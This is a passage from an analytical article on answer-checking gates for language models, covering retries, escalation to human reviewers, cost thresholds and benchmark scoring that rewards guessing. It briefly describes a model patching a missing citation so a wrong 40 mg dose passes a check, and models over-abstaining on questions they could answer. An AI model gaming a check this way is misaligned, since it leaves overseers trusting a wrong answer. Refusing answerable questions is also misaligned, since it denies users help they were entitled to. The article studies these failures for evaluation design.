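| Definite verdicts that were wrong | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The experiments, including those with a second model, cost about $20 in total API fees. In a smaller test on 100 questions, asking the model again without the definitions corrected only one option, which suggests that new information helps more than a second try.

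However, the definitions may not explain most of the gain. The model marked only 95 options unknown, and the second round corrected 64 of them. A gain of 4.2 points is about 168 options, so more than 100 of the corrections must have come from options that already had a definite verdict. The published second-round prompt also states that exactly one option is true, a useful hint missing from the first round. The figures don't entirely fit the described procedure, since accuracy by question rose from 82.9% to 92.5%, or 96 questions, although at most 95 questions contained an abstention.

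On MedQA, another set of medical questions, the lookup raised coverage from 98.6% to 99.9%, but the error rate among definite verdicts rose from 1.2% to 1.5%. SNOMED CT also lacks treatment guidelines, so it would not have supplied the nurse's dose limit.

### Why repeated retries let errors through

A system can also respond to a failed check by generating new answers until one passes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and its results for the three dates are independent. The chance that it blocks all three is 0.9³, or 73%, so the chance that the system releases a wrong date is 27%. With ten wrong dates, it would be 65%.

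Retrying also gives correct answers more chances to pass, so its effect on selective risk depends on the questions. Suppose the model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly, and the check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per question, the gate releases 72 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, a selective risk of 2.7%. With up to three attempts, it releases 79.9 correct answers and 5.4 wrong ones, and the risk rises to 6.4%. The model always gets about 16 of the 17 questions that reach a third attempt wrong.

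If every attempt at every question had the same 80% chance of being correct, retries would raise coverage from 74% to 98% and leave selective risk at 2.7%. Real questions fall somewhere between these cases.

Feedback from the check can let more wrong answers through. If the software reports that "40 mg" lacks a citation, the model may add one and pass with the same wrong dose. A developer can reduce these risks by limiting the number of attempts, adding evidence between them, and testing the complete loop as a single gate. To keep the total share of wrong answers accepted at 10% over three independent attempts, the check can accept only about 3.5% of them on each attempt.

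### Passing the decision to a person

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels data for online shopping by sending each item to a direct model, a more expensive reasoning model or a person. It sent 305 of the 1,405 test items (21.7%) to people. The models were right on only 34% to 40% of those items, compared with 75% to 80% of the rest.

Based on the published figures, the models correctly labelled about 78% of the 1,100 items left to them, compared with 68% or 69% if either model had labelled everything. If the reviewers were always right, overall accuracy would be about 83%. Even a perfect choice between the two models, without human review, would reach only 79.1%. This required 305 human reviews, about 121 of them for items the direct model had already labelled correctly.

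Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, as in Chow's rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) trained a model to refer a decision to a person whenever the expected cost of an error exceeded the cost of a review. The model did this almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were. Without that information it made up estimates, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. Ordinary software can easily do the arithmetic, so the hard part is estimating the chance of an error.

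*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and set it at 0.64 of the cost of an error. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The direct model was wrong on about 60% of the shopping items sent to people, so reviewing them would have cost slightly more than the errors it prevented.

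Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add the cost of computation. Their system passes a question from a small model to a larger one and then to an expert, and adjusts its thresholds to minimise

P(releasing a wrong answer) + λ₁ × computation + λ₂ × P(abstaining)

With λ₂ set at 0.1, ten referrals added as much to the total cost as one error. On 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three datasets but no clear advantage on the fourth, MedQA. The simulated expert always supplied the correct answer, but a real reviewer who had only the first page of the leaflet might approve 40 mg.

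### Correct answers, time and computation

Chauhan's results show how badly a gate can do when its check doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model checked whether the text of the cited pages supported each of 41 multiple-choice answers.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, so released | 22 | 3 |
| Unsupported, so blocked | 15 | 1 |

Without the gate, 37 of the 41 answers were correct, an accuracy of 0.902. Enforcing the gate would lower accuracy to 22 of 41, or 0.537, because the benchmark scores a blank answer the same as a wrong one. Chauhan therefore used the gate only to report its verdicts, not to block answers.

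Chauhan attributes the fall to the scoring, but the check was also at fault. Blocking made the released answers slightly less reliable, raising selective risk from 9.8% to 12%. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and an error loses c points. The score is 37 − 4c without the gate and 22 − 3c with it, so the gate is worthwhile only if c is more than 15. The gate described at the start, which blocked 8 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, is worthwhile if c is more than about 0.6. With only four wrong answers, Chauhan's test is too small to show how the check would perform elsewhere. The 15 correct answers without support may have come from the model's memory, or from pages it did not cite.

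Losing many correct answers can still be reasonable if errors are harmful enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a model with a penalty of 10 points per error, and the model skipped about a third of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. A version trained without a penalty got 75.2% of the skipped problems right. But with the 10-point penalty, answering them would have scored about 0.752 − 10 × 0.248, or −1.7 points per problem.

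A system can answer fewer questions and still give more correct answers. In one of *MuninAI*'s tests, coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8% while selective risk fell from 51.8% to 10.4%. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore rose from 41% to 56%. Blocking alone cannot raise this share, so the system must also have improved the answers themselves.

A gate delays even the answers it releases, because the user cannot read the text while the model is still writing it. The check may add little computation. In Chauhan's system, the support check accounted for 97 of the 1,029 model calls made for 126 questions. Retries add more computation. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, the model makes an average of 1.4 attempts per question overall and 2.7 on the hard ones.

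### How scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks lead developers to pursue the wrong goal. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so it outscores "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring. Access to documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" after a failed search. They published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

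They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that better scoring cannot fix the problem, because a model cannot detect that its answer lacks support and "I don't know" is, on this view, just another pattern of text it learns to produce. That seems too strong. Wagner found that hidden states contain some information about false premises, and the models in *Honesty over Accuracy* did not abstain at random. In one comparison, the version trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all problems but only 33.6% of those that a more cautious version skipped.

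A more practical objection is that current models don't reliably follow a stated scoring rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the prompt announced heavy penalties, and that telling them to use their own confidence made almost no difference. Models can also abstain too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. These results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose proposal is meant to change how developers train future models. But they do favour applying the threshold in separate software, which improved scores on a set of very hard questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

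For the nurse, the threshold of 0.95 from Chow's rule corresponds to scoring 1 point for a correct dose, 0 for a referral to the pharmacist and −19 for a wrong dose. In either form, the rule works only if p is the real chance that the dose is right, and the model's own probability of 0.97 for "40" is not that chance.
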